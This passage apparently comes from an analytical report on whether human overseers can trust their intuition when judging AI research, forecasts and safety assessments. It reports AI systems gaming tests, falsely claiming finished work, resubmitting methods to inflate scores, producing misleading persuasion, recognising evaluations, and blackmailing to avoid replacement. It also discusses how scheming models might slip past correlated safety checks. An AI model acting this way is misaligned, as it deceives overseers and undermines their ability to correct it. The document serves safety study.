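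More recent evidence points the same way. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80 per cent, a 48 per cent increase. In a test called Marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but a satisfied user hasn't necessarily tried to check anything, so these results don't settle how often reviewers are misled.

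### Reviewers who know the system is usually right

A reviewer's judgement can also fail when errors are no harder to detect. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. It gets worse when people have a lot to think about at once. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. Training an AI on approval can make its errors less detectable, and automation bias can stop a capable overseer from looking for them.

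In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They began with Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people working with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On the exam-style questions, people whose final answer was right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those whose answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't talked to it at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest.

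This strategy can work well without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers in a four-option exam and guesses the rest, scoring 55 per cent on average. A model gets 70 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person replaces their guesses with the model's answers, they score 40 + 0.7 × 60, or 82 per cent. But if a later model gets 90 per cent right, including everything the person knows, the two together also score 90 per cent, and the person adds nothing. The 2022 result may therefore have depended on people knowing things that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

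The number of messages doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear in the 2022 reading task, where people had no time to finish the story and so couldn't have known many answers in advance. Their success on that task needs another explanation.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and few participants would have known the answers. The first experiment used GPT-3.5 and the second used GPT-4, both now old models. Their initial answers were right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

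In the first experiment, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions and then asked the model about each. Half also saw the model's arguments for both options. In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

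| Who answered | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| People without AI | 55% | 73% |

Neither kind of extra help produced a significant overall improvement, but the opposing arguments made people more cautious. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about three if they had seen both arguments, and by about five if they hadn't. People who had seen both were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison in advance. But the probabilities stated by people who had seen both were less accurate overall, because the model was right three times out of four, so being confident in it usually made those probabilities more accurate.

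Some people in the first experiment did catch the model's mistakes. In 72 conversations, the participant got the answer right although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from several replies. Wen and colleagues found contradictions less often after training, so this skill may not help much with a system that is consistently wrong.

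The second experiment gave people much more time and access to outside sources, but they still did no better than the model alone. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested research questions were likely to help. In the first group, people who received the questions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72 against 74 per cent). The difference disappeared in the second group, who earned extra money for correct answers.

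More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. In their explanations, they often mentioned finding nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but it can't justify an average rise in confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones, and someone starts out 75 per cent confident. If they find no contradiction, their confidence should rise to 83 per cent. If they find one, it should fall to 27 per cent. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 per cent to about 60 per cent (0.6 × 83 + 0.4 × 27). If searches never found contradictions, it should stay at 75 per cent.

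So people probably gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model, although misleading online sources on these questions could have had the same effect. Their confidence rose less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't completely credulous.

The ten people who worked without AI in the second experiment were a separate group, not randomly assigned. Their accuracy varied much more than that of the other participants. Two of them got 90 and 88 per cent right, better than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two others got only 50 and 58 per cent. Ten people are too few to prove much, but seeing the model's answers may have moved both weak and strong participants closer to the model's accuracy. If so, showing overseers a model's answers would make the weakest more accurate and the best less accurate.

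### Will AI errors be harder to recognise?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers will have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated research than in human research. Part of their argument is the selection effect in the example of the 100 errors, where training on approval leaves the errors that people don't notice. The effect could also get stronger over time. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for this, with the limits that Chandna and colleagues identified. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strong the effect is in current research systems.

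They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI working as a researcher might write a test for whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and put the word "scheming" in the test file's name. If the other model can see the name, it can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check for it and could let it through, even if it would be easy to fix.

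Some separate evidence suggests that human and AI errors differ. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) measured how predictable the wrong steps in mathematical solutions were to a language model. Human students' wrong steps scored 0.110 and AI-generated ones 0.327. Rewriting the students' work in a standard style lowered their score to 0.060, so presentation alone doesn't explain the difference. But the research concerned AI judges, which struggled with the students' reasoning. It doesn't show that human reviewers struggle with AI reasoning, although that seems plausible for anyone who has mostly corrected human work.

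AI errors may also be correlated. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they may all make the same mistake, whereas human researchers at least differ in education and experience. Suppose five analyses each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If they come from copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong 10 per cent of the time, and they will agree with each other. A reviewer who has learned to trust a conclusion when several colleagues reach it separately could easily give this agreement too much weight.

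Human research has correlated errors too, because researchers share assumptions and reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues claim that shared training adds to the problem, but they don't measure how much. They also predict that some future arguments will depend on concepts people can't follow, but nobody can test this prediction on today's systems. A more immediate problem is that AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it, and reviewers in a hurry will miss errors they would otherwise catch.

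Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. They report that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. An overseer can expose such a false claim by running the code. These figures show that recent systems sometimes produce the appearance of success when they can't complete a task, but not that this appearance would fool a careful reviewer.

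### New cues, and cues that are hard to fake

One reply to these worries is that reviewers can learn. The frequent ChatGPT users whom Russell and colleagues tested had learned cues that no earlier reader needed, and most of them could still recognise text from a new model. Bowkis and colleagues say that in most fields, later research or real-world events expose the mistakes that reviewers missed. People can then find out what those mistakes had in common.

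Retraining reviewers requires somebody to reveal the errors they missed. In the example, the reviewer who catches 9 of 26 errors learns nothing from those 9 about how to spot the other 17. Even when reviewers learn a new cue, developers may use their improved ratings to train the next system, and the new cue can then fail as the old one did. Developers could slow this down by keeping some reviewers' ratings out of training, though these reviewers will probably share many of their cues with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues expect that carefully selecting and training judges will help but won't be enough on the hardest tasks. Whether it is enough depends on how well retraining works.

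Another reply is that some cues are harder to fake than others. A system can add references without doing any research, but if the overseer looks them up, they help it win approval only if they exist and support the claim. Similarly, a program that fails a correct test is wrong, however tidy it looks, and the surest way to pass is to do what the test requires.

A passed test is much weaker evidence. In Wen and colleagues' study, one program passed all the tests its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the original set. If the reviewer had picked four tests at random from that set, the program would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of passing them all (0.268⁴). The reviewers' tests were simple and predictable, and training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Tests protect an overseer better when they are varied, the system can't alter them, and training hasn't already rewarded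 the system for passing them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled reviewers far less often. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by rewarding correct answers on tasks where they can check them, but those are also the tasks where overseers need intuition least.

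## Which kinds of advanced AI work lack the conditions?

Overseers judge everything from bug fixes to claims that a new AI system is safe to release, and these kinds of work vary widely in how well they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The table rates six kinds of work. Stability means how long a lesson stays true. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of these things.

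| Kind of work | Validity | Speed and clarity of feedback | Cases to learn from | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering with tests | High | Minutes to days, mostly clear | Thousands | Fair |
| Tuning against a measured target | High for the target, uncertain for what it stands for | Under an hour, clear but noisy | Hundreds | Fair |
| Research taste | Some | Weeks to years, often ambiguous | Few of one's own, many in print | Low |
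| Forecasts of AI progress | Some at short range, unknown at long range | Months to decades, clear if the question is precise | Few independent ones | Low |
| Conceptual and philosophical work | Unknown | Usually none | Many arguments, few settled | Unknown |
| Overall safety assessments | Unknown | Late, one-sided and sometimes unsafe to get | A handful | Low |

### Engineering and measured targets

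Engineering with tests comes closest to meeting the conditions, because engineers see programs run or crash thousands of times. AI agents are also good at this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents had six days to work on open research questions. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that was running them. Engineers mainly lack feedback on faults that take years to appear. The work is also only fairly stable, because each new AI system may make new kinds of mistakes.

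A measured target is a score that people have agreed to treat as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and deferring to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again.

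The score used three to five public benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which drops sharply if any one fraction is small. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third, its geometric mean is 0.20, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60.

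The agents' methods worked on all ten problems. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen's team paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

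Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't an even contest. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points above that method's true value. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

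Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. When a trial takes half an hour, the agents can try every idea, so nobody needs good intuition about which one will work.

However, the score covers only what the benchmarks contain. A failure that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, and some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. The checks for lost ability covered mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged something else. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Above all, a higher score on a deception benchmark doesn't show whether the benchmark captures the deception that matters. A person has to judge that, and gets much slower feedback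 than the agents get on their scores.

Success on small models may not carry over to large ones, either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which the agents' most effective method produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Chen and colleagues did better with a newer agent, Claude Sonnet 5, which took about 60 hours to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so 65 per cent may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

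### Research taste

Research taste is a researcher's sense of which ideas and questions are worth pursuing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested one part of it that has right answers. The researchers took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 48.9 per cent of the pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

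With only 45 pairs, the true accuracy of such a vote could be from about 35 to 63 per cent, so the specialists may have some skill. Wen and Si's team also describes the pairs as a challenging subset. But the other figures don't suggest much skill. The best specialist on each topic averaged 60 per cent, while the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs each would be expected to get about 69 per cent. Individual specialists agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for five people tossing coins.

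Publication makes the task harder in one way, because hopeless ideas seldom reach a conference paper. The study therefore measures how well specialists choose between two ideas that both looked good enough to test. Specialists might still be good at rejecting hopeless ideas.

Like the pathologists who rated Hodgkin's slides, the specialists seem to have had useful information but not combined it well. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, now an old model, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It then predicted 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs correctly. On the 45 pairs the specialists judged, it got 64.4 per cent right, only seven more pairs than they did. That difference could easily be chance, but its result on the full set could not. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that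 fine-tuned models could learn to predict which ideas would succeed. Wen, Si and colleagues report that complicated mathematics often misled the specialists into preferring an ineffective idea, which may partly explain why they combined the information poorly.

It isn't clear what the trained model relies on, though. Its designers tested it for hundreds of superficial preferences and found it fairly robust, but they can't rule out that it uses cues that will stop working. It was right on 21 of 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

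Researchers have little chance to learn from their own results. Each of those unpublished ideas took an average of 103 hours to implement. At that rate, the 85 cases needed to detect a cue that correlates with success at 0.3 would take over four years of full-time work. Researchers can read about others' results much faster, but papers mostly report successes.

Taste also includes judging whether finished research is good. The machine learning conference NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been rerun.

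The committees disagreed on a quarter of decisions, but two committees that each accepted 25 per cent of papers at random would disagree on only 37.5 per cent. Agreement corrected for chance is 1 − 25/37.5, or about 0.33, half of what Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for with their news experts. If half of the variation in scores is noise, the correlation between scores and a paper's true quality can't exceed about 0.71. It may be much lower, because the half that committees share could reflect shared fashions as well as quality.

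Kirgis and colleagues tried to get better judges for AI-written research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, with $3,000 of model use for each question and extra computing for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

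One agent tried a few ways of detecting when data has changed, and when they failed, it concluded that no signal inside the model could help. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents gave up on their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes when Kirgis's team repeated one of the tasks.

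These authors come closer to meeting the conditions than an ordinary reviewer does, since they had already learned which approaches to the question work. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That might matter a lot with a different pair of papers, but here anyone can check that a sweeping conclusion rests on a few failed attempts, so the rejections don't depend only on taste. The study can't show how well the authors tell good AI research from bad, because they saw no good AI papers.

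The agents also asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who raised many of the same problems as the human authors. But the reviewers listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, so someone still had to decide which were fatal. The agents responded by adding caveats.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Before running these experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their collaborators what would happen. The collaborators knew how the agents would work but hadn't seen the research questions.

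| Possible outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper good enough for a weak acceptance | Median chance of 30% | Both rejected |
| Some findings that interest the original authors | Median chance of 60% | Yes, minor ones |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| Technical errors the agents can't get past | 9 of 11 expected them | No, apart from one bug |
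| Obvious faults in the paper's format | 7 of 11 expected them | Both papers were too long |

The collaborators were broadly right about the agents' judgement and wrong about their engineering. The two median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.125, better than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. But both concern the same two projects, so they are weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

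Longer-range forecasts have missed by more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records about the coming decades. The strong forecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. A single miss is weak evidence, since events with a 9 per cent chance do happen, but the specialists erred in the same direction as the collaborators did about engineering.

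Experts sometimes expect too much of AI, so we can't correct their forecasts by assuming they are always too cautious. The economists and machine learning experts in METR's 2025 study expected AI to speed developers up, but it slowed them down. Experts seem to underestimate what AI systems can do on a well-defined test and may overestimate how much that helps people at work, though two or three examples are too few to be sure.

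A forecaster can answer hundreds of questions about AI and still see few independent cases, because most of the answers depend on how fast the whole field moves. If the errors in *n* forecasts correlate with each other at *c*, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Fifty forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth about two. Someone who did well on 45 of the 50 may only have been right once, about the general trend.

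Short-range forecasts have some validity, because a recent trend often continues for a while. That was also true of many of the political questions Tetlock studied. But it is hard to know when a trend will stop. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes continuing exponential improvement, and perhaps a recent upward bend as AI speeds up its own development, and it explicitly presents these views as intuitions. If progress does bend upward, a forecaster whose sense of pace comes from earlier years will expect too little progress, and will find out only afterward. Forecasts about the 2040s won't produce feedback in time to help anyone making decisions now.

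### Conceptual and philosophical work

Some questions about AI never resolve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls number-go-up tasks, researchers try to improve a measured score. In normal science, they can test ideas with experiments. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to evaluate the work by thinking about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks humanity has a weaker record of consensus and progress in these fields.

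The definition doesn't depend on how hard or abstract the thinking is. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could check it against mathematics and observation. The definition does cover questions such as what it would mean for an AI system to respect human values that are still changing.

Philosophers might claim to have trained intuition about such questions. In *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010), Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues examined that claim. Philosophers often test theories against imagined cases, such as whether one may push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. Experiments had found that ordinary people's verdicts on cases like this could depend on irrelevant things, including which other case they had just read. Some philosophers replied that the experiments tested amateurs and that trained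 philosophers would resist these influences.

Weinberg's team answered that this is an empirical claim and needs evidence, since long training doesn't always produce skill. They considered three things philosophers might gain from training: better-organised concepts, mastery of well-established theories, and practical skill at thinking about hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers' verdicts from the influences seen in ordinary people. Philosophers also get weaker feedback than chess players, since a chess player who misjudges a position tends to lose, while a philosopher who misjudges a trolley case may still get published.

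Timothy Williamson replied in 2011 that Weinberg's team had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Training in most academic subjects improves judgement within the subject, so critics should have to show that philosophy is an exception. He also pointed out that trained philosophers are likely to pay closer attention to the details of an imagined case, a skill that students visibly acquire.

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, which is good evidence that expertise in philosophy doesn't protect against order effects. Philosophers' verdicts may still be better in other respects, but that would be hard to test because there is no agreed list of correct verdicts.

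Williamson's point about the burden of proof matters less for an overseer than in a debate between philosophers. A philosopher may reasonably keep using a method until someone shows that it fails, but an overseer needs some positive reason to think a philosopher's verdict about an AI system is right before relying on it. Philosophers do get usable feedback on part of their work, because a colleague can produce a counterexample to a definition or show that a conclusion doesn't follow. Their expertise is probably fractionated, with real skill at finding flaws in arguments and unknown skill at judging which premises are true.

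Colleagues can't easily identify the best judges either. One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that in science, people with good judgement can keep collecting evidence until everyone else has to accept their conclusion. Bad philosophical ideas survive because nobody has that kind of evidence. People who hold them can gain senior positions and hire like-minded people, so reputation becomes a poor guide.

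Another commenter thinks Carlsmith draws the line in the wrong place, because ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. His example is two measurements of how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers, so somebody has to realise that one experiment isn't measuring what its designers thought. Carlsmith accepts this but says that once someone suggests the explanation, people can probably test it.

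The commenter's reply is harder to answer. A researcher can usually check whether a missing idea matters once an AI system identifies it, but has nothing to check if the system reports that nothing is missing.

### Overall safety assessments

An overall safety assessment uses all the evidence to estimate how likely an AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. The assessment could be a long formal document, one person's judgement, or a survey of a company's research staff. It combines most of the difficulties of the other kinds of work, because someone has to choose which research to rely on, interpret it, and predict how a new system will behave in situations it hasn't yet met.

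Researchers can't measure safety directly, because that would mean putting a powerful system where it could do serious harm and seeing whether it does. As proxies, they test whether the system answers honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal workings, and study weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. A person then has to judge how well each result applies to the real system. For example, a test might detect deception in a small model that was trained to deceive. Nobody can learn from experience whether the test would also work on a large model that became deceptive on its own until someone has seen such a model.

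*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by Charlie Griffin, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. In medicine, testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in a patient, while giving it to a patient is direct but may be fatal. Developers who want an AI system to make money can move fairly gradually from safe tests to direct ones. They can let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money, and then perhaps let it run a company. A failure at any step costs money, but they can learn from it and try again. Griffin fears that no such gradual steps exist for aligning the most capable systems. If the final test is to release a superintelligent system and it is misaligned, there may be no second attempt.

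Feedback is also one-sided. A developer that judges a system unsafe and doesn't release it never learns whether the judgement was right. If it releases the system and nothing bad happens, it may still learn little. For example, suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of scheming, and a schemer would be patient enough to have only a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself in its first year. A year without incident would lower the chance that the system is scheming only from 20 per cent to about 18, but the developer's staff will probably feel that the year has proved them right.

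There are also very few cases. A company that released four major systems a year would need about 21 years to reach 85 systems, even if it eventually learned the truth about every one. By then, the early systems would have little in common with the latest ones.

Weighing the evidence is difficult even if every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20 per cent before anyone reads the papers. If the theory is right, a safe system would pass the test in every paper, and a scheming one would have an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each. Someone who trusts the theory completely will conclude that the chance of scheming is about 1 in 4,000 (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ against 0.8).

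If there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case any system would pass, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 5 per cent. That is roughly 200 times higher than if the theory is assumed to be right. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 5 per cent. The arithmetic is simple, but noticing the shared assumption and estimating the chance that it is wrong both take judgement, and a reader who has just finished ten reassuring papers is badly placed to do either.

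Assumptions can also fail together without warning. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had treated this as impossible would lose its value at once. If an overseer tried to simplify the assessment by asking an AI agent to pick out the few most important papers, the result would depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

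### Does work on current systems supply the feedback?

Some researchers at AI companies are more hopeful, because they get a lot of feedback from the systems they already have. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how Anthropic measures progress. One AI agent puts a model into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model judges the result. Leike had grown nervous in early 2025, as models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning cheated on tests and deceived people. Within six months, Anthropic's models were behaving much better in these audits, and other companies' models also improved. Fairly simple changes to the training data almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid replacement.

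Leike thinks people don't need to be able to judge a superintelligent system, only to build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, and trust it to solve the harder problem. Much of the research has measurable targets, and he says judgements of taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. Where models lack taste, they could try many things and repeat the interesting results. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this for problems with good benchmarks. But in the two open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agents had plenty of chances to try something else and didn't use them well.

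Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns the idea into a procedure. Developers train a model, then examine it in several largely independent ways, including looking at its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. The proposal relies on the hope that the warning signs will stop after a reasonable number of attempts, and that a model without them will very probably be aligned.

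If six checks each catch half of all misaligned models, fewer than 2 per cent get past all six when the checks' misses are independent, but half get past when all six miss the same models. Anthropic suggests testing for shared misses by having one team build a deliberately misaligned model that tries to evade every check, but it admits that a failed attempt is only indirect evidence, because misaligned models could differ in many ways.

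The second hope also depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the checks together catch 95 per cent of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, and developers retrain until a model passes. The first model to pass is misaligned about 5 per cent of the time if half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and about 31 per cent of the time if nine in ten do. A long run of failures before the first pass is therefore a bad sign, even though it may feel like progress. As Anthropic recognises, repeated attempts could also weaken the checks, because each change to the training selects for models that don't set them off.

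Anthropic defends its approach partly by saying that there had been essentially no naturally occurring cases in which a model was misaligned in a way that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. Its newest example at the time was Claude 3.7. But developers might never have noticed such a model. These are the missing cases in Hogarth's account of wicked environments, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it appears. It is still some evidence, since users might have discovered some of them after release.

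Leike addresses a related worry, that models behave well because they recognise a test. His team removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the model became less aware and better behaved. Worse behaviour would have been alarming, so the result is evidence against the worry for that model. It doesn't show what would happen with a model that researchers couldn't read as easily.

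Leike acknowledges that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what current models do, and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria. Anthropic also expects its assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* takes a middle position, arguing that alignment is improving, but too slowly for the rising stakes, and that the remaining work needs many rounds of experiments. It adds that if models started to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment.

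Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. If he is right, overseers could rely mostly on judgements from the upper rows of the table. They would still have to decide when the AI researcher had become trustworthy, which is an overall safety assessment.

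The feedback that Leike and Anthropic describe is real, and people who spend years finding and fixing misbehaviour in AI systems may well develop good intuition for it. The danger is that they will also trust this intuition where they have had no feedback, much as Kahneman saw psychotherapists' confidence in their short-term judgements carry over to long-term ones. A researcher's feeling that the latest model is safe may come from experience with fixing visible problems, but that experience includes no models that hid their problems successfully.

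Griffin identifies continuity between systems as one of the main points in dispute. If each system differs only slightly from the last, experience with the old one is a good guide to the new one, and overseers can correct their judgement as they go. Leike expects the transition to be gradual. But small changes in ability can still abruptly change what researchers learn from a test. If one system recognises a staged shutdown nine times in ten, a slightly more able one might recognise it every time. In a hundred staged shutdowns, researchers could see how the first system behaved in the ten or so it mistook for real, but they would have no such cases for the second.

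## Can the missing conditions be supplied?

If a task has regularities but people get poor feedback on it, someone can design better feedback. For example, a reviewer who never hears what became of rejected proposals could follow up on some of them. Practice can't help with a task that has no regularities, and it may do harm, because people grow more confident with experience.

For much advanced AI work, nobody knows whether there are valid cues to learn. One way to find out is to train people on some cases and test them on others. If they beat chance on the new cases, valid cues exist, but failure could mean either that there are none or that the training was bad.

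### Adding feedback where there is something to learn

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (2015), Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues describe training pigeons to read medical images. The birds earned food for correctly sorting slides of breast tissue into benign and malignant. In about two weeks they went from chance to roughly 85 per cent correct, and they could also sort slides they had never seen. They learned to classify suspicious masses in the training mammograms too, but failed on new ones. Testing them only on the training images would have made it look as if they had learned both tasks.

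People can learn this way too. In *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images* (2020), Johnston and colleagues asked novices whether single slices from abdominal scans showed appendicitis. The novices improved within a few hours, including on new images. They learned little if they heard only whether they were right, and more if the researchers also showed them where the appendix was. This fits the lens model studies, in which feedback on outcomes alone made no detectable difference. Anyone who trains overseers should probably point out each flaw as well as tell them that there was one.

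The Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast political events, tested training for four years. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a course of less than an hour, which taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 per cent better than those of untrained ones. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.18 and 0.19, which is a modest gain but a large one for such a short course. However, the course taught people to reason more carefully, so the result is weak evidence about training intuition.

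The course on infections in newborns was closer to training intuition, because it taught new nurses the cues that experienced nurses had been using without knowing it. Kahneman and Klein report that the course spread widely among nurses, but they give no figures for how many infections its graduates caught or how many false alarms they raised. The course is therefore a good example of how to pass on cues, but not evidence that doing so improved judgement. A hospital could test this by training half of its new nurses first and comparing the two groups on the same recorded cases.

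### Learning from systems better than oneself

These courses all relied on someone who already knew the answers. Overseers may need to judge work that the AI system does better than any person, so it matters whether people can learn from a machine that outperforms them.

Professional Go players have done so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, estimated the player's chance of winning after KataGo's best move and after the move played. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so chances of 55 and 52 per cent gave a score of 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion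 Lee Sedol in 2016 and other strong programs appeared.

Go players had always been able to learn from the clear result of each game. But that result reflects all the moves together, and a player can win despite a bad one. A program can assess each move separately. Go may therefore have had regularities that professionals couldn't find until they had better feedback.

The timing alone doesn't prove this, since AlphaGo's victory also brought the game new attention. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones and the overall gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

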